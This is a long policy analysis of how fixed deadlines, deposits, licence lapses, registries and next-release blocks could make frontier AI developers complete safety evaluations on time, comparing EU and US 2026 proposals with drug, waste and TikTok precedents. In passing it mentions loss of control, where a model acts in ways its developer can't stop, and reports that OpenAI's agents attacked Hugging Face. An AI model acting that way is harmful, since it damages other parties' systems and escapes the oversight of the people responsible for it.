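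The model stays available throughout, unless the Commission orders otherwise. Under the present Act, developers don't need permission to release a general-purpose model, so they have no authorisation that could expire if they miss a deadline. Japan's therapies and Europe's conditional drugs did have such authorisations.

### Fifteen business days for a model report

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

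Signatories to the Code must prepare a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, covering how the model behaves, what risks the developer found, how it reduced them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer should normally send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must meanwhile provide an interim report that gives its reasons for releasing the model.

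For a model released on Monday 7 September 2026, the full report could have arrived as late as Monday 28 September. This is the closest that either California or the EU comes to a deferred evaluation with a due date, since there is a named document, a recipient, a number of days and something to read in the meantime. However, the 15 days are for writing up results, not for running a trial that takes months, because the developer is supposed to have completed its risk assessment and judged the risk acceptable before the release.

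The Code provides no penalty if the report hasn't arrived on 29 September. The AI Office can remind the developer, demand documents under the Act or start proceedings that could lead to a fine. Missing the Code's deadline doesn't by itself prove a breach of the Act, because the Code is only one way of complying. Missing it would still be awkward for a signatory, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

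The good-faith condition lets the AI Office refuse the extra time at the start if it doubts a developer's good faith, and the full report is then due at release. A developer that used the 15 days and delivered nothing might find it hard to get them again for its next model. That would be a real but small disadvantage, since the developer could avoid it by finishing the report before launch.

Later changes are harder to track. Kwon and Casper point out that developers must reassess a model when it changes materially, but decide for themselves which changes are material. A developer could improve a model in many small steps, judging each too small to need a new assessment. The Code partly covers this by requiring an update at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with some exceptions. The six-month limit is useful because it depends on the calendar, but a late update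 again has no automatic consequence.

### High-risk duties that moved to 2027 and 2028

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run medical devices. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. National authorities, not the Commission, generally enforce these duties. Most of the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but those for AI inside products that already had their own safety rules were due to start on 2 August 2027.

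The EU's legislature moved both dates, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the earlier group's duties would have begun, and it gave that group 16 more months. The amendment did not change when the Commission's enforcement against general-purpose models starts.

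The case for postponement was practical. The Act relies on technical standards to explain requirements such as adequate risk management, and the European standards bodies were well behind schedule. Several governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies argued that they would have to spend money on compliance before knowing what it required, and might have to spend it again once the standards appeared. In 2025, dozens of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause.

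Digital-rights groups and other critics replied that the delay would leave people unprotected for longer from faulty or discriminatory systems in areas such as hiring and credit. They also said it favoured companies that had waited over those that had prepared on time, and would encourage industry to lobby against the next deadline.

I think the practical case for delay was good, because rules that nobody can interpret protect people poorly. But the outcome shows a weakness in using a date to speed up work on a standard. Under the American hazardous-waste law, companies that needed landfills had reason to press EPA to finish its rules, and Congress did not change the dates. European companies also stood to lose if the standards were late, but they found that they could also ask the legislature for more time.

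Changing the law was at least slow and public. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and completing it took eight months and votes by the European Parliament and the member states. By contrast, an American president suspended the TikTok ban by signing an order on his first day in office. A developer with one overdue evaluation would struggle to get a statute changed in time, although a whole industry facing the same deadline might succeed.

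The Commission first proposed postponing the high-risk duties until some months after it had confirmed that the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final version uses fixed dates, so the duties will begin without a Commission decision even if the standards are late again.

The delay will permanently exempt some systems. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply either way. A recruitment tool launched in October 2026 would have been subject to the rules under the original date, but under the new one an employer could still be using it in 2030 without its maker ever having had to comply.

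## Deadlines and defaults in the 2026 proposals for US federal law

In June and July 2026 the White House, two AI developers and a group of House members each set out how the US government should deal with risks from frontier models. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from early June, lets developers volunteer early access to their models. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, and Anthropic (2026) published its own Advanced AI Framework eight days later. Khan (2026) reproduces OpenAI's blueprint with a critical commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In July Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

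The four texts differ a great deal in ambition, but under all of them the developer can release its model or keep selling it if a deadline passes and officials do nothing.

| Text | What is due | If officials do nothing | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of government access before release, if the developer agrees | The developer can release | Powers under other laws |
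| OpenAI's blueprint | A government evaluation before release | The developer can release without penalty | Nothing in the evaluation process |
| Anthropic's framework | Regular risk reports and independent evaluations | Models stay available | An agency's decision or a lawsuit, depending on the option Congress chooses |
| FRONTIER Act | A yearly filing, and outside assessments at least every six months | Models stay available and nobody collects a fine | A court injunction or an emergency order |

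### Thirty days of voluntary access

Under the executive order, a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Because developers take part voluntarily, the 30-day limit presumably ends only the government's early access, and the developer can release the model even if the testers have not finished.

By one account, lobbying cut the period from 90 days. The length affects which tests are possible. Testers can question a model about biology within a month, but a laboratory trial with novices might not fit even into 90 days. But fewer developers might volunteer if the wait were longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a 90-day period could have lasted the whole time between the two releases.

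Cooperating with government testers did not protect Anthropic from the compulsory order against Fable, which came less than two weeks after the executive order.

### OpenAI's rule for a late evaluation

OpenAI wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The evaluation would become compulsory once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

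The blueprint leaves the time limit to Congress. If CAISI hasn't finished its evaluation by then because it lacks staff, hardware or anything else, the developer may "deploy without penalty".

The best argument for this default is that an underfunded agency could otherwise stop every release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit four models a month and CAISI can evaluate two. If every model had to wait for its evaluation, 24 would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait another year. Officials who disliked a company could also leave its model at the back of the queue, which would give the company less to challenge in court than a written order would. After the dispute over Fable, developers have some reason to worry about this.

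Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release is a legitimate aim, but she objects that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. In the example, half the models would be released without evaluation. CAISI would have no completed findings on those models for developers to publish, so most of the public pressure meant to replace a veto would disappear too. Developers would still be liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit could not undo harm such as a biological attack.

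Under OpenAI's default rule, a developer that expects an embarrassing finding benefits if CAISI is slow, whereas the 1984 hazardous-waste law gave companies a reason to help the EPA finish. OpenAI asks Congress to fund CAISI properly and let it hire quickly, but the rule gives developers little financial reason to keep asking.

The blueprint also doesn't specify when the deadline period begins or what happens if the developer causes the delay, for example by answering CAISI's questions slowly. OpenAI's rule would need a condition like the one in the EU's pesticide law, which requires the delay to be beyond the applicant's control.

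### How much could CAISI evaluate?

An earlier House draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. If CAISI spent the whole $100 million on the roughly five American frontier developers, it would have about $20 million a year for each and nothing for its other work.

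Khan expects CAISI to run short of people before computing power. Testing a model takes little computing power compared with training it, though CAISI would need secure computers for classified work. The specialists who can design the tests earn more at AI companies, and faster hiring rules wouldn't close that pay gap. Under OpenAI's plan, the same scarce experts would have to write standards, certify private assessors and find a way to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development.

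Khan suggests giving CAISI enough money for its workload or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension would help with a temporary rush but not a permanent shortage of capacity. If CAISI could evaluate two models a month and the limit was 30 days, a 30-day extension would give it time to evaluate four models that arrived together. If four new models arrived every month, about half would still be released unevaluated, only a month later.

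Congress could also allow the release on time but defer the evaluation by giving CAISI a new date to finish it. The blueprint's rule sets no such date.

### Anthropic's next-release block

Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the latest risk report. A missing report or evaluation would be a violation even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

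Anthropic recommends fining developers that fail to carry out a required evaluation. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue, but Anthropic doesn't specify a percentage. At the EU's maximum of 3 percent, a developer that earned revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a full year could owe about $2 billion.

Anthropic offers the stronger remedies only as options for lawmakers. One is a *next-release block*, which bars a developer from deploying its next model until the overdue evaluation of an earlier one is finished.

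Suppose an evaluation is due on 1 June and the developer's next model will be ready on 1 September. On 2 June the agency sees that the evaluation is missing and imposes the block or asks a court to do so. Customers keep using the current model, so the developer loses nothing until 1 September. From then on, it loses the revenue the new model would have added. If that is $20 million a day and the evaluation arrives on 1 October, the developer loses $600 million.

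This puts pressure on the developer without taking away a service people already use, which the order against Fable did. It also targets the right model, because a successor often has the abilities of its predecessor and more. If nobody has checked the earlier model for a particular danger, releasing its successor could make that danger worse.

However, a developer that has just released a model can be months late before the block affects it, so a daily fine would have to cover that period. The block also keeps customers longer on the model whose evaluation is missing, even if its successor would be safer.

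The law would also need to define "next model" carefully. Otherwise, a developer could try to avoid the law by calling an improved version an update, offering it only to selected partners or using it inside the company. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders has wording that could help. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the named model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs. The order also binds the developer's affiliates.

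A developer could also try to lift the block with a hurried evaluation. The framework partly addresses this by counting an evaluation as a violation if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked the time or access to do the job well. It is also a violation if the risk assessment or the evaluator finds that the developer's models still pose a significant risk of catastrophe with their safeguards in place.

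### Who would impose the block

Under Anthropic's framework, the agency "may pursue" the block, so the block isn't self-executing. Congress could make it automatic for missing evaluations, since the agency would need only a due date and a check of what the developer had published, whereas the other violations require judgement. An automatic version would also need a clearer timetable, because the framework sets a six-month limit for risk reports but no date for the evaluator's review.

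Anthropic suggests several safeguards to keep the agency from abusing its powers. The agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to treat developers with similar models alike, and developers could challenge a remedy in a fast court procedure. A stricter option would make the agency sue before it could impose any remedy. For imminent catastrophic risks, the agency could impose a temporary remedy, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

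If a block applies only after the agency wins in court, and the case takes six months, the developer can release its next model, and perhaps the one after that, before the judgment. If the block applies immediately and the developer has to challenge it, the developer is the one that needs a quick ruling. Courts would review the block in either case, but an immediate block does more harm when the agency is wrong, so a judge would need to rule within days or weeks.

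### The FRONTIER Act's operating bar

The FRONTIER Act places heavier duties on "large" developers, defined as those that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and publish risk assessments when they release a model. They must generally report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

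Violations carry fines of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a 90-day delay could cost up to $90 million. That is about a quarter of the smallest deposit calculated earlier for the same delay.

The US attorney general has to sue to collect the fine. State attorneys general who have signed up to receive the developers' reports can also sue, so one official's refusal to act would not prevent enforcement the way it did with TikTok. But while a federal case is pending, no state can start a case over the same violation, and any state case already under way must pause. A US attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a suit and pursue it slowly.

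One clause looks much more like an automatic lapse. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. It must renew the statement every year. If the statement expires on 1 March, operating the model becomes illegal on 2 March, with no decision needed from an official.

However, the model would still be running on 2 March. The clause sets a fine of $10,000 a day, and an attorney general has to sue for that too. Anthropic earns $10,000 in less than five seconds. A government lawyer might also claim the general fine of $1 million a day, which covers the same part of the bill, but courts often apply a specific penalty instead of a general one. Taking the model offline would require an injunction. Unlike the TikTok law, the clause does not penalize companies that host the product.

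The disclosure statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. It includes nothing about safety, so a developer could miss an assessment and still have a valid statement. Congress could change this by requiring the statement to include proof that the developer has submitted every evaluation due so far. One overdue evaluation would then make it illegal to operate the model. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must already publish a list of developers that have filed, so customers could see which developers were not on it. An attorney general would still have to enforce this ban.

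### Assessments that wait for the first licence

"Very large" developers, which have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, must also retain a licensed private assessor. The annual auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the assessor must also judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough.

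This duty begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor that can take a client, or 90 days after a developer becomes very large, whichever is later. The Under Secretary has 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, but no deadline for granting the first licence.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due on 30 June. If the first licence followed on 1 January 2028, existing very large developers would have until 1 January 2029 to retain an assessor, and the first report might arrive in mid-2029. If the Under Secretary never granted a licence, the duty to retain an assessor would not begin.

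Licensing is quite likely to start slowly. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry, yet most people with the right experience have worked for AI developers. It must also show that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable protection against catastrophes. Khan points out that there are hardly any qualified outside auditors today, and that loss of control, one of the main risks, has no accepted method of measurement. She suggests that government staff could assess the few frontier developers directly, which might be quicker than creating a private profession. The bill could also have set a date after which CAISI would do the job if nobody had a licence.

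It would be unfair to punish a developer for failing to hire an assessor that doesn't exist. But developers lose nothing while the licensing office is slow.

The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, external audits and incident reports. This restriction has no delayed start, while the federal duty to publish a safety framework begins a year after enactment. Courts might have to decide whether "new" spares laws already in force, such as SB 53. If it doesn't, for a year developers would have no state or federal duty to publish a safety framework.

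### After the assessor reports

Once an assessor has a client, it must deliver a report at least every six months. This duty is not in the clause that lists developers' violations. The assessor could lose its licence for a late report, but the developer would not be fined unless it had broken another rule, for example by denying the assessor access. This protects a cooperative developer from a slow assessor, but it also means that the model stays on sale while the report is overdue.

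If a report recommends corrective action, the bill sets short deadlines. A developer that receives the report on 1 March must tell the assessor by 15 March what it has done or intends to do. The assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion.

A developer that misses its deadlines faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill itself sets no fine for a reply that arrives on time but that the assessor considers inadequate. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might cover such replies. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check what the developer had done.

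An assessor that learns a favourable finding is no longer valid has seven days to report this. Brundage and colleagues wanted findings to lapse automatically when the model changes, but under this proposal someone has to notice the problem first.

### Expiry dates for the government's orders

The bill's expiry clauses end the government's restrictions on a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. A model could therefore be off the market for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal, and without a renewal the developer could put it back on sale.

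Breaking an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, a thousand times the fine for operating without a disclosure statement. Wilful violators could also go to prison.

These limits address several complaints about the order against Fable. Under the bill, an order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would be enough. The Secretary would have 14 days to decide on a developer's request to lift the order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could no longer use export rules to do so. The government might still claim that an export order rested on some other ground.

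To issue an emergency order, the Secretary would need evidence that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An overdue evaluation would not be enough, even though completing it on time might have supplied that evidence.

### The bill's progress in Congress

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), three from each party. It shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and as of September it listed no later action. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

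By mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws. Roll Call says the override would last three years, but the bill's July text gives it no end date.

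In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was drafting a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, partly to formalize the administration's testing, which Hawley called informal. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

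The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

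## Which designs would bind AI developers

The federal proposals of 2026 mostly rely on an official to punish a missed deadline. Drafters of a stronger rule can compare eleven existing laws, rules and orders, some of which worked much better than others.

| Case | Trigger | Who has to act | Size | Override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug studies | Missed milestone | FDA, to fine or withdraw | Up to $15.1 million, or loss of approval | FDA, by accepting an excuse or doing nothing | 30 percent of open studies off schedule in 2024 |
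| Japan's cell and gene therapies | Expiry after three to seven years | Company, to reapply with evidence | Loss of approval | Health ministry, for up to three years | One refused, one withdrawn, one fully approved |
| EU conditional drugs | Expiry every year | Company, to apply; Commission, to refuse | Loss of authorisation | Commission, by delaying its decision | Blenrep left in 5 months, Translarna in 18.5 |
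| US trial registry | One year after a trial's main completion date | FDA, to send a notice and fine | About $12,000 a day in 2019 | FDA, by doing nothing | Eight notices, no fines |
| Coal-mine bonds | Breach of the permit | Company, to earn its money back; regulator, to take the bond | Estimated cost of restoring the land | Regulators, by accepting self-bonds | Money was enough in about 52 percent of forfeitures |
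| US hazardous waste | Fixed date | EPA, to issue a standard | Ban on land disposal | EPA, for up to two years on listed grounds | EPA finished by the final date |
| EU pesticides | Expiry after a fixed term | Commission, to renew, refuse or extend | Loss of approval | Commission, with no limit on the number of extensions | Approvals ran years past expiry |
| TikTok | Fixed date | ByteDance, to sell; attorney general, to fine | Up to $850 billion | President, by not enforcing | Hours offline, sale a year later |
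| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Secretary's letter | Anthropic, to win back permission | Loss of two models | Commerce Secretary | Back on sale after 19 days |
| California's SB 53 | Breach of the developer's own framework | Attorney general, to sue | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, by not suing | No public sign of a fine |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breach of the developer's duties | Commission, to fine or restrict | Up to 3 percent of turnover | Commission, by doing nothing | No power to fine until August 2026 |

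### Who held what the company wanted

Companies hurried when someone else controlled something they wanted. Japanese manufacturers needed a new approval, coal companies wanted their deposits back, and American factories needed a landfill. When an official had to take away something a company already had, the company usually kept it.

Among the cases in the table, bigger threats did not work better. The largest fine kept TikTok offline for only a few hours. The EPA met most of its main waste deadlines, or missed them by only days, because neither the agency nor the factories could expect an easy reprieve.

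The cases give mixed evidence on how much a rule's wording matters. Blenrep and Translarna fell under the same renewal rule, but one drug lasted more than three times as long as the other after the first vote against it. Japan's ministry can extend a term fairly easily, yet two weak products still left the market. Congress allowed only one short extension for TikTok, and the president ignored the limit. The number of people who wanted to keep the product probably explains more of these outcomes than the wording does.

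Fable's removal was the quickest in the table, and it followed an official's decision, which complicates the case for automatic rules. Self-executing consequences are meant for a government that would rather not act, since one that wants to act doesn't need them. Only the TikTok case tested such a design on a product with a very large number of users.

### A 90-day deadline and a 49-day release cycle

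Suppose a developer releases a model on day 0 and promises an evaluation of loss of control, the danger that the model acts in ways its developer can't stop, by day 90. It releases a successor on day 49, and at this pace a third model will be ready on day 98. One tracker put the median gap between a leading lab's releases at 49 days in the first months of 2026, according to R&D World (2026), and at about 170 days in 2023. The developer delivers the evaluation on day 120.

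The table assumes that the escrow agent pays out a $333 million deposit in daily instalments over 90 days. That deposit is the smallest calculated earlier for a developer of Anthropic's size.

| Design | Day 49 | Day 90 | Day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic lapse | Successor ships | Permission for the first model ends; the successor stays on sale | First model can return |
| Time-limited conditional release | Successor ships with its own 90-day term, which ends on day 139 | First model's term ends, unless a pending application keeps it alive | Regulator receives the evidence and decides whether to grant full permission |
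| Escrowed penalty | Successor ships with its own deposit | First deposit starts to drain at $3.7 million a day | Developer has lost $111 million and recovers $222 million |
| Public status registry | Successor's evaluation appears, due on day 139 | First evaluation becomes overdue at midnight | Entry changes to "done, 30 days late" |
| Next-release block | Successor ships, because nothing is overdue yet | Block starts, so the third model can't ship on day 98 | Block ends and the third model ships 22 days late |

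None of the designs stops the successor on day 49, though it may well share any dangerous tendency of the first model. By day 90 many customers will have moved to the successor. If the first model still brings in 5 percent of the revenue of a company like Anthropic, a lapse costs at most $3.7 million a day at the profit margin assumed earlier, and less if the remaining customers also switch. If the lapse covers both models and they bring in half the revenue, it costs $37 million a day and takes the service away from far more people.

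Fast releases make the block stronger, because a late developer reaches its next launch within eight days. At the 2023 pace, the successor would not have been ready until day 170, so a block would not have penalized a developer whose evaluation arrived on day 120. However, no untested successor would have been on sale in the meantime either.

Restarting the clock at each release would be a serious drafting mistake, because a developer that launches a model every 49 days would never reach day 90. Letting the developer test the successor instead of the old model makes sense, since a report on a model that few people use has little value, but the original due date should stay. The law could also make the evaluation due on day 90 or when the successor is ready, whichever comes first, so the successor would have to wait for the test. That rule would be hard on developers whose tests need three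 months.

### Developers that can afford to be late

A developer with billions in quarterly revenue can ignore every fixed fine in the comparison of cases except TikTok's, which nobody collected. The EU's percentage fine is large enough to matter, but the Commission has to decide to impose it.

The $333 million deposit is enough to deter a 90-day delay if the developer puts the chance of a bad result at 10 percent and is sure to forfeit the money by delaying. But the developer pays the deposit before release and learns more afterwards. If alarming results on day 60 raise its estimate to 50 percent, the deposit would have to be five times as large. Few companies would pay the difference voluntarily, and a regulator that demanded it would need to know what the developer had seen.

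A lapse or a next-release block adjusts better, because its cost depends on what the models earn at the time. If the third model would add $20 million a day, as in the earlier example of the block, the 22-day wait would cost the developer $440 million, four times what it loses from the deposit. A registry costs the developer nothing directly, so its effect depends on customers large enough to withhold payment.

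### What AI companies spent on politics in 2026

A developer losing $3.7 million a day has good reason to ask for an extension, since 30 days would save it $111 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The extension would save the developer almost fifteen times what those three companies spent that quarter. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same period, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

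Campaign spending was larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the November elections. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the total at $72.3 million.

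The AI industry was funding both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a network whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm had raised more than $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift to the nonprofit, bringing its donations to $40 million, and barred the group from using the money to influence elections. In the same announcement, Anthropic called for independent evaluations and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models.

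Gage finds that groups favouring tighter rules outspent their opponents by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, though some of them were funded by unions, tech workers and Democratic donors rather than AI companies. An advocate who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" was wrong about campaign spending. But a company's support for a rule doesn't prove that the rule is good. Leading the Future's backers believe that regulation entrenches established firms, and Anthropic could post a $333 million deposit far more easily than a new competitor.

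The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it had entered, including the South Carolina Senate race, where it had spent $4.8 million. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

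It is hard to tell how much the money mattered. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most of the losing candidates would have faced that swing anyway. The super PACs had also mostly avoided close races. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

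Election spending can be useful even when it fails to win races. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, a writer who tracks this spending, said that a main purpose was to send a message to other candidates who might support stricter rules. After the vote, White argued in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the cryptocurrency industry's leverage had depended on lawmakers' fear of its super PAC, and that they now had much less to fear. AI companies may have lost leverage for the same reason.

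An extension for one late developer attracts less attention than an election, and the developer may need to persuade only one office. Publishing extensions might make officials hesitate to grant them, because in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Automatic lapse is the design most exposed to political pressure, since users who lose a service will lobby alongside the developer, as TikTok's did. A forfeited deposit takes nothing from users, and to reverse it an official would have to return money to a company that had missed its deadline, which is hard to defend in public. The next-release block falls in between, because few people campaign for a model they have never used, but business customers may already have plans for it.

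### When the evaluator is late

Suppose the developer in the example gives an outside evaluator full access on day 30. The work takes 30 days, but the evaluator has a queue and can't start until day 90. The report again arrives on day 120, and this time the developer has done nothing wrong.

If the law punishes the developer anyway, the amount it loses from the same delay depends heavily on the design. A block would cost it the same $440 million as before. A lapse would also hurt its customers. If the escrow agent only freezes the deposit until the report arrives, a developer that could earn five percentage points more on that money elsewhere loses about $1.4 million over the 30 days. If the missed deadline has no consequence, the public is exposed for another month to a danger that nobody has measured.

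Arguably, the developer should bear the consequence even here, because it chose to release before testing and earns money from the model while everyone waits. But that would bring back the problem that motivated OpenAI's default rule, since a hostile or underfunded agency could delay developers.

Separate clocks would deal with most of this. The developer's clock would stop on day 30, when the developer had handed over everything the evaluator needed, and the evaluator's clock would start. The registry would publish both clocks and the dates of each information request and answer, so a developer that caused the delay by replying slowly could not attribute it to the queue. While the evaluator's clock was running, the deposit would stay frozen and a block could last at most 30 days. After that, another evaluator could take over, if one was available. Brundage and colleagues list how to increase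 the number of audit providers quickly without lowering quality among the field's most urgent problems.

### Tests that meet the date and miss the danger

A deadline can also make the work worse. The best-known evidence comes from the FDA, which since 1992 has aimed to decide on new drugs by set dates in return for fees from their makers. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before its deadlines went on to have more safety problems in use than drugs it had approved at other times.

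The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports. Carpenter corrected several errors the agency had pointed out, but replied that the agency's own records also had errors and stood by the conclusion. In the revised data, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of the 88 drugs that the FDA approved near its deadlines between 1993 and 2005 later turned out to have severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so moving even a few from one group to the other could noticeably change the result.

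A larger difficulty is that hard cases take longer. Reviewers may need until the last week to assess a drug with worrying data, and the drug may then prove dangerous because of the problems the data showed, not because anyone rushed. An FDA official also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, so the comparison group is small and possibly unusual.

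Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) revisited the question with richer data. Decisions again clustered just before deadlines, and approvals from those last days had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out obvious explanations and that the data still contained clear errors.

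Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this dispute by studying dates unrelated to any particular drug. Approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in those periods have significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link is strongest for the drugs that regulators rushed most. Reviewers might still leave difficult files until December, so the study doesn't settle the matter. But it makes coincidence less likely, and some loss of quality near a deadline seems the better explanation.

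The FDA's deadlines apply to its own reviewers, so the closest parallel is an AI evaluator that must certify a model by a fixed date. A developer testing its own model has a stronger motive to hurry than that evaluator does, because a careful test may find something that reduces its sales.

Harsh and sudden consequences probably make this worse. With a lapse on day 90, a tester who notices something odd on day 88 has two days to explain it before the company loses its market. With daily instalments, five more days of work would cost $18.5 million, which a large developer can afford. Carpenter and colleagues wanted the FDA to rely more on staffing and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times. Developers' fees could pay for more AI evaluators.

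Another remedy is to recheck evaluations that arrive just before the deadline. A Cato Institute brief on the study by Cohen, Gurun and Li describes a "holding tank", in which regulators re-review some of the drugs from busy periods before final clearance. For AI, a second team could repeat part of any evaluation that arrives in the last week, while the escrow agent keeps the deposit frozen. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They want auditors to choose their own measures, not just confirm the company's.

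Conditional release is the best safeguard against weak reports, because a regulator has to judge the evidence before granting full permission. But that judgement takes time and invites the kind of repeated appeals that kept the drug Translarna on sale. A deposit or registry rule that depends only on whether a document has arrived is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but a developer can easily satisfy it with a poor report.

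### Combining a registry, a deposit and a block

The designs fail in different ways, so a law could use several in sequence. For the example, the sequence might look like this:

1. Before release, the developer pays the deposit, and the registry lists the test, the model version, the evaluator and the due date.
2. If the evaluator has not recorded the report's arrival by the end of day 90, the entry becomes overdue. The escrow agent has a standing instruction to follow the registry and starts paying out the deposit.
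3. The same entry starts the next-release block. A developer that launches its third model anyway forfeits the rest of the deposit at once.
4. On day 180, when the deposit is gone, permission lapses for every model that depended on the missing evaluation. Customers have had 90 days of public warning.

With releases this frequent, any grace period before the block has to be shorter than eight days. Letting the deposit drain for 30 days first might seem fairer, but the block would then start on day 120, miss the third model, which ships on day 98, and have nothing to stop until day 147.

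The law could allow one 30-day extension, which the developer would have to request before the due date. The registry would show the reason for the extension and the name of the official who signed it. The extension would postpone the forfeiture but not the block. Otherwise the developer could launch its third model on day 98 with the evaluation still missing, so it would gain more from the extension than the time it needed for testing.

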